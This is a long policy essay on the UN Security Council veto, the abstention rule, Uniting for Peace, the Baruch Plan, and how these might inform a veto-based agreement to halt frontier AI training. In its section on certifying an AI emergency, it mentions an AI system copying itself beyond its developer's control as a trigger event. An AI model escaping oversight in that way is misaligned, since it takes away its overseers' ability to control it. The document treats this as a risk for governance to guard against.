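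Members often observed the rule in the early years. In February 1946, France and Britain abstained on the draft about their troops in Lebanon and Syria, though they denied that a dispute existed. Britain abstained in 1947 on its disputes with Albania and Egypt. India and Pakistan each abstained on votes about their conflict while they sat on the Council in the early 1950s. The last member to cite the rule when standing aside from a vote was Argentina in June 1960, after Israeli agents had seized the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on its territory. Security Council Report cites a scholar who found 16 breaches of the rule between 1952 and 1990.

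Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) says that, apart from Britain in 1947, no permanent member had shown interest in raising the rule. Their silence makes sense, because each might someday be a party to a dispute and want to vote on it. Elected members had less to lose but raised it only sporadically.

In March 2014 Russia vetoed the draft resolution on the Crimean referendum, and nobody on the Council said that it should have abstained under Article 27(3), which requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes. Australia brought up the rule seven months later and may have been referring to that veto, according to SCProcedure. After the invasion of 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained as a party to the dispute, and Ecuador and Sierra Leone later made similar complaints. In the Pact for the Future, world leaders called for states to follow Article 27(3).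 But when the Council debated its working methods in November 2025, the only speakers who raised the rule represented nine states outside the Council.

Security Council Report wrote in 2014 that the duty to abstain seemed to have vanished "under a tacit agreement". Kato (2025) disagrees in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, arguing that members remain legally bound. The protests since 2022 support this view because they make it hard to argue that states have accepted the rule's disappearance. Council members still ignore the rule.

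### Disputes, parties and chapters

To enforce the rule, someone would first have to show that a dispute existed. The Charter also speaks of "situations" that might lead to a dispute, and a member can claim that a vote concerns only a situation. Kato answers that a dispute and a situation can exist at the same time, so calling something a situation does not remove the duty.

The meaning of "party" matters more for most recent vetoes. Russia is plainly a party to its dispute with Ukraine. It is less clear whether Russia was a party to the Syrian war, or the United States to the war in Gaza. Council members have discussed whether the rule should cover a state that gives another substantial diplomatic, political and military support. A definition that broad would cover Russia and the United States in those wars, but it might also bar elected members that had helped either side from voting.

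Finally, the draft has to fall under Chapter VI, which sponsors seldom cite. They sometimes leave the legal basis vague to help members agree. The sponsors of the February 2022 draft on Ukraine removed its reference to Chapter VII to win China's support, which also strengthened the argument that Russia had to abstain. The draft had eleven votes, so it would have passed if Russia had abstained.

The Council's president can rule on such questions, and under the Council's rules of procedure the ruling stands unless members overturn it. But the presidency rotates every month, and Russia held it in February 2022.

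Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) argues that the duty to abstain is nearly worthless because it is limited to Chapter VI. Under that chapter the Council mostly calls on the parties to negotiate or go to arbitration, so a party gives up little by abstaining. This somewhat underrates Chapter VI, which also lets the Council investigate disputes. A working abstention rule could keep an accused state from blocking an inquiry into its own conduct.

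Security Council Report suggests that sponsors cite Chapter VI when the rule may apply. The General Assembly could also define the rule's terms or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Either would make a breach easier to identify, but a permanent member could still vote and the Council could still count it.

### Whether atrocity vetoes are unlawful

Some lawyers argue that a permanent member already breaks international law if it vetoes action against atrocities. Jennifer Trahan of New York University bases this argument on the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, the Genocide and Geneva Conventions, and the norms that no treaty can override, such as the ban on genocide. In *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly* (2023), she also considers the legality of Russia's vetoes on Ukraine and urges states to make more use of the duty to abstain.

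The argument is most persuasive for genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide. A vote in the Security Council is one such means, so a state that vetoed an effective measure might breach that duty.

Sceptics point out that governments worded their 2005 statement on the responsibility to protect so that it would not legally oblige the Council to stop atrocities. A breach of such a duty would also be hard to prove, because a member can nearly always claim that a draft resolution would have made matters worse, as Russia did when it blocked the referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court. A court would then have to judge what the resolution would have achieved.

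Trahan suggests that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether vetoes that block action on atrocities are lawful. Slovenia's president made the same appeal in September 2025. The opinion would not be binding. If the court found such vetoes unlawful, critics would have a stronger case against them, but the Charter contains no procedure for cancelling an unlawful vote. A finding that they were lawful would weaken the campaign for restraint.

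### Vetoes before and after 2022

India has argued that resolution 76/262 failed to deter anyone. Its ambassador said members used the veto 18 times between April 2022 and 2024, up from four in the two years before, according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*.

These figures exaggerate the change. By SCProcedure's list, four is the number of drafts blocked in 2020 and 2021, while members cast six vetoes on them. From May 2022 to the end of 2024 they cast 19 vetoes on 16 drafts. The comparison also starts from an unusually quiet period, since vetoes blocked only one draft in 2021. Equal periods of four and a half years on either side of the resolution show a smaller increase:

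| Subject of the blocked proposal | October 2017 – April 2022 | April 2022 – October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1 | 3 |
| Israel and the Palestinians | 2 | 10 |
| Syria | 7 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 22 |

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for most of the increase, and neither began because of the resolution. The fall in vetoes on Syria is not good evidence that the debates worked, because fewer arrangements there still needed the Council's approval and the Assad government fell in December 2024. The totals do not show how many vetoes members would have cast without the resolution, but they give no sign that it was a strong deterrent.

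Individual cases are not much clearer. The United States vetoed a Gaza ceasefire draft in February 2024, faced a debate in the Assembly in early March, and abstained on a ceasefire demand three weeks later. The debate may have added to the pressure, but so did the rising death toll and warnings of famine. The United States later vetoed three more ceasefire drafts.

After Russia blocked a renewal of aid deliveries to Syria in July 2022, the Council agreed on a shorter renewal within days. Denmark thought pressure from the elected members might have helped. The Assembly debated the veto only after the Council had agreed.

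It is even harder to show that the atrocity pledges changed anything, because France and Britain had stopped using the veto long before they made them. A real test would be a draft resolution on atrocities that threatened an important French or British interest.

### What public debate achieves

Supporters of resolution 76/262 say that making permanent members justify their vetoes in public is valuable even if they cast just as many. Before 2022, a member could defeat a resolution without facing the countries outside the Council that were affected by the result. Now those countries can hear its reasons and respond. The 13 debates held by the end of 2025 covered 14 of the 20 proposals blocked since the resolution was adopted, and the Assembly dealt with the other six in emergency sessions.

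On 26 October 2026 the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said there had been 21 meetings, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026). Only 15 debates on individual vetoes had been held by then, so Rahman may have included the Assembly's annual debates on the veto in general. He also urged members not to let the meetings become repetitive.

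Public reasons are useful because others can compare them with what a government does later. But a member that sees nothing wrong with the veto will feel little pressure to apologise for using it. The day after Rahman spoke, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI quoted Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva. She said the veto was a safeguard that the UN's founders had deliberately included, and objected to calling it a defect or a procedural obstacle. China defended its veto on the Iran panel in similar terms, telling the Assembly that it had acted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", according to Global Issues.

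A debate can also come too late. According to The Rio Times, the Assembly's president scheduled the debate on Western Sahara for 10 November, nine days after the UN mission there stopped work. Hidden vetoes don't trigger a debate, so a permanent member that wants to avoid a debate has a reason to threaten a veto privately instead of casting it.

### Certifying an AI emergency

If the United States and China could each veto a halt to frontier AI training except in an emergency, someone would have to certify that the emergency existed. If each government decided for itself, it could reject an inconvenient warning, just as a signatory of the Code can dismiss a draft resolution as not credible.

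France has considered having the Secretary-General refer mass atrocities to the Council, either on his own initiative or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or fifty states from different regions. The head of a technical body could do something similar for AI. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues already allows a Director-General who finds a security risk to tighten the limits for thirty days, after which the two countries regain their veto.

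As with the Director-General, a deadlock over the appointment could leave the certifier's post empty unless a deputy took over automatically. The certifier would also need access to the companies' internal test results and incident reports. Refugees, journalists and satellite images can reveal a massacre even if the government hides it, but a dangerous result in an AI laboratory may have no outside witnesses.

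An obligation to abstain would not solve the problem with only two countries. If the accused country abstained, its rival would decide alone. If both abstained because both were training frontier systems, nobody would be left to vote. The rule would work better with several other members whose votes could decide the outcome.

The parties could instead list specific events that count as an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Resolution 76/262 works reliably partly because nobody disputes whether a veto was cast. But an AI incident would be harder to confirm, and the list might omit the danger that arose.

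They would also have to decide who could declare the emergency over. If only the certifier could do so, an overly cautious certifier could keep training stopped even after both governments wanted to resume. If the certification expired after a month, a government that disagreed with it could wait until then and use its veto.

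## Uniting for Peace and other routes around a veto

If a veto blocks the Security Council, governments can take the question to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto. They can also act without the UN. Both routes leave the veto intact but are meant to reduce its effect.

### Resolution 377(V)

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat, so the other members could recommend military help for the South without facing a veto. The Soviet ambassador returned on 1 August and blocked further decisions on the war. The United States, which led the forces defending South Korea, then turned to the Assembly.

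On 3 November 1950 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 377(V), *Uniting for peace*, by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions. Under the resolution, the Assembly takes up a threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression if the Security Council fails to act because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly can recommend "collective measures", including armed force after a breach of the peace or act of aggression. If it is not in session, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request.

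Nine members of the Council (seven when it was smaller) can invoke the procedure by referring a matter to the Assembly, and the veto does not apply because the referral is procedural. A majority of UN members, currently 97, can also invoke it by requesting a session. Any important recommendation then needs two thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions don't count as votes, so 80 votes in favour are enough if no more than 40 members vote against.

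By Security Council Report's count, the Council has made eight referrals and the Assembly has invoked the procedure itself five times. The Council made no referrals between 1982 and 2022. The Assembly needs the procedure less than it used to because it now meets throughout the year. Article 12 of the Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, but in practice both bodies now work on the same conflicts.

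The Assembly cannot compel states to follow its recommendations, because under the Charter only the Council can issue binding orders against an aggressor. The 1950 resolution's sponsors tried to compensate by asking every member to keep trained military units ready for UN service, but few governments offered any.

The Assembly has recommended force under the procedure only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the UN forces in Korea after China had entered the war. Scholars disagree about whether this recommendation added anything to the Council's decisions of the previous summer. Some lawyers argue that the Assembly can recommend helping a state defend itself, but cannot recommend force that the Charter would otherwise prohibit.

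### Suez and Hungary

The first two emergency sessions began three days apart in November 1956. Israel had invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal after Egypt nationalised it. In the Council, Britain and France vetoed a call for a ceasefire. They also voted against sending the matter to the Assembly, but lost seven to two, with two abstentions. On 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5, with six abstentions, to call for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

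The invaders did not stop at once. UN News' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024) quotes Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld telling the Assembly that, with less than two hours left before the proposed ceasefire, none of the three governments had accepted it. British and French paratroopers landed on 5 November, three days after the Assembly's call.

Britain gave way mainly because it was running out of money. Investors were selling the pound, and the Bank of England was spending its reserves to support it. According to the International Monetary Fund (2001), Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, had hoped for American help and counted on the Fund as an apolitical second source of help. The Imperial War Museums recount that President Dwight Eisenhower instead pressed the Fund to refuse. The United States also withheld emergency oil supplies while the canal was blocked. Britain accepted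 a ceasefire on 6 November and announced a full withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the Fund approved $1.3 billion in credit.

The Soviet Union also threatened Britain and France, even with weapons of mass destruction, according to Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)*. American pressure probably mattered more, because Britain needed dollars and oil immediately and the Soviet threat may have been a bluff.

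The Assembly made the retreat easier. On 4 November it gave Hammarskjöld 48 hours to plan a UN force that would supervise the end of the fighting. Britain and France could then present their departure as a handover to the UN. They left by 22 December, and Israel completed its withdrawal by 8 March 1957, according to UN Peacekeeping. Eisenhower had also threatened Israel with sanctions, Christopher Klein writes on the History Channel's website.

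The force could stay in Egypt only with Egypt's consent. According to UN Peacekeeping, the force withdrew in May and June 1967 at Egypt's request. War between Egypt and Israel broke out within three weeks of that request.

The procedure ran just as smoothly for Hungary, but it changed nothing there. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest on 4 November 1956 to crush an uprising against the communist system. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution the same day, and the Council voted ten to one to call an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly then called for a Soviet withdrawal by 50 votes to 8, with 15 abstentions. The Soviet Union ignored the call and kept troops in Hungary until 1991. The government it had installed in Budapest refused to admit UN observers. A UN committee interviewed 111 witnesses outside Hungary and published its findings in 1957.

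No other country had the power over the Soviet Union that the United States had over Britain. The Soviet Union did not belong to the IMF and traded little with the West. Only military force might have made it back down, and the United States would not risk war with another nuclear power over a country in the Soviet sphere. Moscow also had more to lose, since a free Hungary could have encouraged revolts across Eastern Europe.

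### The Congo and the unpaid bills

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied within days, Belgian troops intervened, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga declared independence. On 14 July the Council authorised Hammarskjöld to give the Congolese government military assistance. About 3,500 UN troops had arrived by the time he reported four days later.

By September the Soviet Union thought the operation was working against its ally, Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba, and it vetoed a draft supporting Hammarskjöld's approach. But the July mandate had no end date, so the operation continued. The Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, which endorsed the operation on 20 September by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly's task was easier than in 1956 because the troops were already in place.

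Paying for the troops was harder. The Assembly split the $48.5 million cost of the operation's first months among the members, then another $100 million for January to October 1961. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for those in the Congo. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter obliges members to share.

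The judges decided by nine votes to five that they were. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of U.N.* (1962) also clarified what the Assembly can do about peace and security:

- The Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", but not exclusive.
- Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council. The Court read "action" as coercive enforcement, which only the Council can order.
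- The Assembly can organise peacekeeping if the states concerned request it or consent. The Suez force met this test because it entered Egypt with Egypt's agreement and had no orders to drive anyone out.

The Soviet judge, Vladimir Koretsky, accused the majority in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koretsky* of playing down the Suez force's military purpose. The Assembly did create an armed force to "secure" a ceasefire. But it also approved Hammarskjöld's plan, which distinguished securing a ceasefire from forcing troops to leave, and the force never tried to force troops out.

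The opinion was only advisory, and France and the Soviet Union still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member whose debts reach two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. To avoid a confrontation over this rule, the Assembly held almost its entire 1964 session without formal votes. In August 1965, the United States gave up trying to enforce the rule. France and the Soviet Union could thus refuse to fund operations they opposed, even though they could not veto the Assembly's budget.

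### Ukraine

On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed the draft on its invasion, the Council referred the war to the Assembly by eleven votes to one, with three abstentions. The Assembly has since voted repeatedly on Ukraine:

| Date | Main content | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Russia must withdraw | 141–5–35 |
| 24 March 2022 | Protection of civilians and access for aid | 140–5–38 |
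| 7 April 2022 | Suspends Russia from the UN Human Rights Council | 93–24–58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejects the annexation of four regions | 143–5–35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Recommends a register of damage | 94–14–73 |
| 23 February 2023 | A just peace and Russian withdrawal | 141–7–32 |
| 24 February 2025 | Repeats the demand for withdrawal | 93–18–65 |

Few states sided with Russia in the early votes, but the war continued. Fewer states supported resolutions that would have practical consequences. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the register of damage, which passed only because 73 abstained. In February 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the resolution that Ukraine and its European allies proposed.

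Russia lost its place on the Human Rights Council immediately, because the Assembly elects that body and can suspend its members. Another body had to set up the register. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, did so in May 2023, six months after the Assembly recommended it. The register is based in The Hague. Russia refused to take part but could not stop it.

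The register records claims for damage, loss and injury, but it cannot award or pay compensation. In December 2025 governments signed a convention to create a commission that would decide the claims. The money would still have to come from Russia, from Russian assets frozen abroad or from other governments.

The Assembly can also gather evidence without invoking resolution 377(V). In December 2016 it created a body to preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria for later trials, and in June 2023 it created an institution to search for the country's missing people. Neither body depended on the Security Council, nor did the OPCW's power to identify users of chemical weapons.

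### Gaza

The Assembly dealt with the Gaza war mainly by resuming an emergency session on the Palestinian territories that it had first convened in 1997. The United States voted against each of these resolutions:

| Date | Main demand or decision | For–against–abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Humanitarian truce | 121–14–44 | Mediators secured a seven-day truce a month later |
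| 12 December 2023 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 153–10–23 | Fighting continued for more than a year |
| 10 May 2024 | More rights for Palestine in the Assembly | 143–9–25 | Palestine received them |
| 18 September 2024 | End Israel's presence in the occupied territory within a year | 124–14–43 | Israel stayed |
| 11 December 2024 | Permanent ceasefire and release of all hostages | 158–9–13 | Mediators secured a truce in January 2025 |
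| 12 June 2025 | Permanent ceasefire, release of hostages and aid | 149–12–19 | Mediators secured another truce in October |

A truce followed some of these votes, but there is little sign that the votes caused it. The agreements came from negotiations mediated mainly by the United States, Qatar and Egypt. The votes may have increased pressure on Washington to seek a deal, but most of the 158 states that demanded a permanent ceasefire had no leverage over Israel comparable to American arms supplies.

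The Assembly had more success with its own procedures. Palestine can now sit among the member states and submit proposals. It still has no vote, because full membership requires a Security Council recommendation, which the United States vetoed in April 2024.

The Assembly also called for a conference on a two-state solution, which took place in New York in July 2025. The Assembly endorsed the conference's declaration that September by 142 votes to 10, with 12 abstentions. Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state later that month. The conference probably helped them coordinate, but each government made its own decision, and recognition did not end the war.

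### Kosovo and coalition sanctions

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop the government's campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It had bypassed the Council to avoid a veto, and it did not turn to the Assembly either, where it could not be sure of a two-thirds majority. On 26 March Russia put a draft to the Council demanding an end to the bombing, which failed by three votes to twelve. Even if the draft had won enough support, Britain, France and the United States, all NATO members, would have vetoed it.

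After 78 days Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw from Kosovo. On 10 June the Council authorised a NATO-led force and a UN administration there by fourteen votes, with China abstaining. Both would last twelve months and then continue unless the Council decided otherwise. Russia voted for this clause, which gave every permanent member a reverse veto, the power to block a decision to close either one.

The Kosovo bombing campaign achieved its immediate aim, but it remained very difficult to justify legally. Koplow (2016) notes in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament* that such interventions are widely regarded as lacking a valid basis in international law, whether or not they succeed. An independent commission set up on Sweden's initiative called the campaign illegal but legitimate.

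Coalition sanctions raise fewer legal problems, because governments can generally decide whom their own companies trade with. They work best if the coalition controls something the target cannot easily replace. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of which were in their own financial systems. Their sanctions on Russian oil were less effective because China and India kept buying it.

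Such measures can also weaken the Council further. An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that states expecting a deadlock may act first and then deal with the aftermath through bilateral arrangements.

### How an outside option changes the bargaining

The ability to act without the Council can also affect votes inside it. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower bargaining with other veto holders whose interests conflict with its own. If the superpower cannot act outside the Council, another veto holder blocks any proposal it likes less than the status quo. If the superpower can act alone or with an ally, the veto holder has to compare the proposal with what the superpower would do without the Council, and may accept terms it would otherwise have vetoed.

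An example with invented numbers helps show why. Possible responses to a crisis range from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a full military campaign). The superpower wants 10 and a rival veto holder wants 2. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its preference.

If the default is 0, the rival accepts any proposal up to 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. Now suppose the superpower can carry out a campaign of 9 on its own, with a penalty of 3 points for acting alone. It then loses 4 points in total, so it prefers any agreement above 6, while the rival prefers any agreement below 9. Both would prefer a resolution at 7 or 8 to unilateral action, although the superpower would still get less than the 10 it wanted.

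The rival may misjudge how credible the threat is. If it thinks the superpower would lose 10 extra points, rather than 3, by acting alone, it expects the superpower to back down, and it rejects anything above 4. The superpower then carries out its campaign of 9, although both would have preferred 7. Voeten finds that such uncertainty can lead to unilateral action that nobody wanted.

The Kosovo settlement fits the model fairly well. In June 1999 Russia voted for a NATO-led force that it would probably have rejected in March. NATO compromised too, by accepting a UN administration and a text that reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty. But NATO's earlier threat to bomb had not produced an agreement, perhaps because Yugoslavia doubted the threat or preferred a bombing campaign to NATO's terms.

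### A body that can only recommend an AI halt

An AI agreement could include a similar procedure. If the United States or China vetoed a halt, a majority of the other signatories could call an emergency meeting within 24 hours, and two thirds could recommend that training stop. If the agreement allowed training by default, training would continue until a government or company that controlled the chips followed the recommendation.

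The country that refused to stop might resemble either Britain in 1956 or the Soviet Union. A few states supply goods that others would find hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments followed the recommendation, they could cut off new equipment. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be very reluctant to put pressure on Washington.

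An embargo on chips would also work much more slowly than a run on the pound. It could delay the next data centre, but a company could finish its current training run on chips it had already installed. The recommendation would therefore be a poor response to an immediate danger, though it might be more useful for preventing a larger system a year or two later.

The recommending body could still help persuade suppliers to act. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that a neutral institution with diverse members informs foreign leaders and their publics about a coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy. An American call for an embargo on China might look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. If two thirds of a diverse group of states had examined the evidence and agreed that a training run was dangerous, the Dutch government would find an embargo easier to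 defend.

Some measures would not need the cooperation of either major power. Members could keep a register of AI incidents, preserve evidence for later claims, and ban products built on models whose developers had ignored the halt. They could also offer inspectors, though either power could later send them home. If both powers wanted to stop but neither wanted to appear to give in, the inspectors could supervise a simultaneous halt, much as the UN force helped Britain and France leave Egypt.

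A supplier coalition would also be an outside option in Voeten's sense. A government that expected an embargo might accept a limited halt that it would otherwise veto. The threat would weaken as that government learned to make its own advanced chips. Misjudging the coalition's resolve would be more dangerous under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, whose last resort includes military strikes.

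A country that could leave the agreement and train by itself would have the advantage in negotiating a restart. If its threat to leave were credible, the other country might agree to lift the halt early in exchange for keeping some inspections, rather than veto the restart and lose them all.

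## Why major powers insist on a veto

Every way of working around the veto leaves it in place, because the permanent members will not give it up. They are protecting their own interests, but there is also a serious argument that the United Nations could not work without it.

### The price of membership

The United States never joined the League of Nations, and the League faltered without it, as Security Council Report notes. The UN's founders gave the major powers a veto partly to keep them committed to the new organisation. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States defended the veto in a joint statement at San Francisco, which France later supported. They argued that nobody could expect them to accept a duty to act on serious matters under a decision they had not agreed to.

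The League's history supports this argument only in part. Every member of the League's Council had a veto, yet the US Senate still rejected membership. Better evidence comes from the 1930s, when the League condemned Japan and the Soviet Union, failed to stop either, and lost both as members. Its rules excluded the parties' votes in some disputes, so in February 1933 its Assembly was able to adopt a report against Japan's conquest of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan opposed. Japan announced its withdrawal a month later. In December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland.

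No permanent member has left the UN, but the five might have joined with a weaker veto. At San Francisco the Soviet Union wanted the power to block even discussion of a dispute. It dropped this demand in June 1945, after an American envoy appealed to Stalin, and signed the Charter that month. All five also accepted a duty to abstain in some votes on their own disputes, although they later ignored it. The need to secure their membership therefore justifies a veto over military enforcement much better than a veto over an inquiry or the choice of a Secretary-General.

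### Peace between the great powers

The veto also keeps the Council from authorising force against a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Security Council Report describes it as a safety valve that lets the permanent members restrain one another and so avoid conflict among themselves.

If there had been no veto in February 2022 and the Council had authorised force to drive Russia out of Ukraine, no government would have been obliged to send troops, just as none was in Rwanda. NATO governments refused to fight Russia because they feared a nuclear war, and a resolution would hardly have removed that fear.

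India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but no veto. The Council has never authorised force against any of them since they acquired those weapons, though it has imposed heavy sanctions on North Korea. Nuclear weapons seem to deter UN military action by themselves. The veto adds protection from sanctions and official condemnation.

The Korean War is better evidence that the veto works as a safety valve against war between major powers. The Council acted while the Soviet Union was absent, and the government in Beijing had no seat and so no veto. China entered the war after American-led forces advanced towards its border under the UN flag. But President Truman had ordered air and naval support for South Korea before the Council recommended military help, so the United States would probably have fought without the Council's backing.

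Since 1945, no two governments holding permanent seats have fought an open war against each other. The veto probably contributed little to this, since nuclear deterrence and the alliances on each side explain most of it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Council members circulated rival drafts but never voted on them, and the American and Soviet leaders settled the crisis through direct messages. There is a stronger case that the veto made it safe for the Soviet Union to stay in the UN. Western governments had a majority in the organisation's first two decades, and the veto kept them from turning it into a military alliance against the Soviet Union.

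### An atomic authority without a veto

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed suspending the veto on matters of atomic energy. That January the General Assembly had created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada, to propose ways of controlling the technology.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American plan to a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its expert advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no country would hold them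 all if the system collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated to make it unsuitable for weapons, but this treatment later proved unworkable.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American proposal, said he would not be a "messenger boy" for that plan and revised it. His version left more of the atomic industry in private hands and called for swift punishment of violators, possibly including atomic attack.

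*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of Baruch's speech to the Commission on 14 June, lists offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the Charter, the Council could punish these only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", referring only to agreements on atomic energy.

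Baruch's main reason was speed. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time for a long debate about what to do.

The clause would have applied only to countries that had joined the treaty and broken it, and any government could still have refused to join. Baruch also made the American offer subject to "constitutional processes", so the US Senate could have rejected the treaty after everyone else had accepted it.

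### The order of steps

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its deposits while the United States still had its bombs.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", meaning that the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little by it, rather than that it threatened to vote against anything in the Council. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game. In his comparison, the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

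Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June that put disarmament first:

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Set up the authority and survey raw materials | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposal once controls are working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking compliance | An authority that owns, licenses and inspects | A committee under the Security Council |
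| Punishing violations | International penalties fixed in advance | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Veto | No protection for violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

Each country's plan would have made the other vulnerable first. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States could still bomb what they found.

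The fear of an attack had some basis, since several American generals favoured a preventive war in the late 1940s. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Soviet leaders also worried that foreign inspectors could weaken the regime's hold on the country, and they expected rival states to control the new authority. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that it would be "in reality, probably… American".

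### The vote and the reasons for failure

Neither side changed its position in the following six months, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme. At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Observers understood the abstentions as an effective veto, because a control system without the Soviet Union would have been of little use. The Soviet Union cast a formal veto when the question reached the Security Council in June 1948.

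With no agreement in place, both countries continued their atomic programmes during the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first. Neither government had expected to lose much from a deadlock. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and many officials expected a long American monopoly, while Stalin thought he could catch up.

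Some evidence suggests that Baruch's veto clause caused the plan's failure. Delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic" soon after his speech, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. *The Manhattan Project* reports that the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto, but that its stated reason for abstaining was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The first detailed attack on the plan in Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, concentrated on the order of steps.

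Some of Baruch's critics at home thought the clause was pointless. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by declaring war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought a veto would matter little once the system had broken down. They were probably right about war, but a veto could still have blocked lesser measures, such as an official finding that a country had cheated or sanctions that bound every UN member. Russia later used its veto to block such measures over Syria.

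Dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, but add that their evidence on Soviet thinking is limited. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

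The Baruch Plan's clause on the veto was more a pretext for the failure of the negotiations than its cause. By the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and it wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed. A Soviet refusal to give up the veto was easier to explain to the public than a dispute about the plan's stages. Baruch had also stressed the clause so heavily that he had little room to compromise on it.

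The Soviet Union still had a real interest in the veto. The final vote showed how often it could expect to lose if every country's vote counted equally. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That explains part of it, but even two governments willing to accept an international authority would have had to agree on which would be vulnerable first.

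### Consent as a reason for a veto over AI

A veto over frontier AI could be desirable in itself, as well as a concession to get rivals to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one could welcome letting any approver halt frontier research across the industry. AI development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders, which might be fair for a technology that could affect everyone and possibly threaten humanity's survival. They think such a veto would be most feasible if existing services could keep running.

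Such a veto would have the opposite default from most vetoes in the Council, because research would stop if an approver refused its consent.

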